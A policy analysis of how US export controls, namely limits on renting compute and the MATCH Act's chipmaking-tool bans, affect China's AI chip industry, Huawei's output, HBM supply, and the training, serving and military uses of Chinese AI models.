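Chinese chipmakers are displacing Nvidia in their home market. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate China's market for AI servers as Nvidia retreated. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chipmakers together to reach that 90% share. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could help improve Huawei's software by pushing it to its limits and showing where it fails, as American developers did with Nvidia's. They may share more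 with Huawei than American companies would with Nvidia, because many publish their models and all want better chips.

The controls have also changed the direction of Huawei's research. Because SMIC cannot buy the machines needed to make denser chips, Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor circuits. Huawei says its first phone chip of this kind has 54% more transistors per unit of area. China can still import most of the machines used to bond the layers. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, made 45% of its sales in China at the end of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

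Chinese companies could, however, supply 90% of the home market simply because Nvidia has left it, while the country has less compute than before. The argument also assumes that Chinese chipmakers lack customers, but Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. It is asking buyers to bring their own memory, so another order from ByteDance will not increase Huawei's output until CXMT makes more HBM. Extra demand can raise prices and attract investment, but new memory factories take years to build, and other US controls restrict the equipment they need.

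Huawei does not plan to use stacked processors in its AI chips until 2030, two years after Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack more advanced ones. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants the controls to stay, compares the companies' published plans. It finds that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The 2027 figure is a forecast based partly on Huawei's own plans.

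The best evidence that the controls speed up China's own chip industry comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese chipmakers used Korean HBM until Washington restricted it in December 2024, and CXMT is now expected to expand its HBM production 20-fold in three years. Beijing would have wanted a Chinese supplier anyway, but the restriction very likely made the work more urgent. Even so, the replacement will still be inadequate in 2028, four years after the restriction. The controls have probably both sped up China's chip industry and reduced China's compute. The reduction comes first and, on Epoch AI's figures, lasts until at least 2030. After that, it is much less certain which effect will be larger.

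### Training, serving users and military use

Limits on foreign compute should affect the training of large models most, because the November rule makes large clusters hard to rent. The Chinese alternative is also weakest for training, which depends heavily on the software that coordinates the chips.

Serving users is easier on Chinese chips because it depends more on memory speed, where they compare better. Huawei's 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second, half as much as Nvidia's B300, and Epoch AI guesses that it also costs about half as much. The chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM amount to about 3.2% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028 when measured by memory speed, compared with 1% by calculating speed. A company can also divide the work among many small sites, each below the licence threshold. The chip shortage would still limit how many people can use Chinese models and how long the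 models can work on each request, which matters more as developers rely on long reasoning to get better answers.

Military users need far fewer chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits per parameter, takes up 500 gigabytes. Six of Huawei's 950DT chips, with 96 gigabytes of memory each, could just hold it, and Huawei should make about 320,000 of them in 2026. An army that wants to run a Chinese model on its own computers can therefore get enough chips whatever happens to data centres in Malaysia. Many weapons use small models or older-node chips, which the limits on renting cloud computing do not affect.

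The effect on the military is mostly indirect. If Moonshot or DeepSeek produces its next model six months later, the military also gets it six months later. That delay could matter for tasks such as finding software flaws, where the newest models are much better than older ones. It would do little to slow the development of guided missiles or surveillance cameras. The limits on renting computing power are therefore a weak tool for the military aims that BIS gave in 2022, and a stronger one for keeping a general lead in AI.

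### Limits on renting compared with limits on tools

The rule on remote access can affect Chinese AI development within months. Its first large effect should come in February 2027, when cloud providers will need licences to continue existing rentals above the threshold. The rule puts at risk up to about a third of the compute that Chinese companies use. The MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking tools would take longer to have an effect, because allies may have until August 2027 to match them and the machines already in China would keep making chips.

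Limits on tools slow growth, so their effect starts small and accumulates. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 implies that Huawei's output roughly doubles each year, from 0.88 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to about 14 million. If the tool ban held growth to 1.5-fold a year from 2027, Huawei would make 1.3 million instead of 1.8 million in the first year, and 4.5 million instead of 14 million in 2030. The 1.5-fold rate is only an assumption, and Chinese toolmakers might do better, but the ban would not have a large effect in its first year at any plausible rate.

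The ban's effect depends as much on which tools it covers as on when it begins. Most of the debate over the MATCH Act has been about immersion lithography machines, which are used to make processors, but memory currently limits Huawei's output. In the short term, the bill may do more damage through its restrictions on CXMT, which the April committee text singled out, and on tools for stacking memory, which the original bill would have banned across China. Epoch AI expects memory to matter less by 2028 and the weakness of Huawei's processors to matter more, so the lithography ban would become more important over time.

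Each measure also makes the other more effective. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Johor will try to buy Huawei's, and a ban on chipmaking tools makes those scarcer. Without that ban, Chinese factories could eventually replace the compute lost to limits on renting. If Washington limited only tools, Chinese companies could rent the compute their factories failed to supply, and Nvidia's output is so much larger than Huawei's that the limits might barely affect them.

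Limits on renting computing power are much easier to reverse than limits on chipmaking tools. BIS could approve a large rental in an afternoon, and the customer could begin training once the provider connected the chips. A Chinese memory factory denied tools in 2027 would still be short of capacity in 2029, even if Washington had lifted the ban by then.
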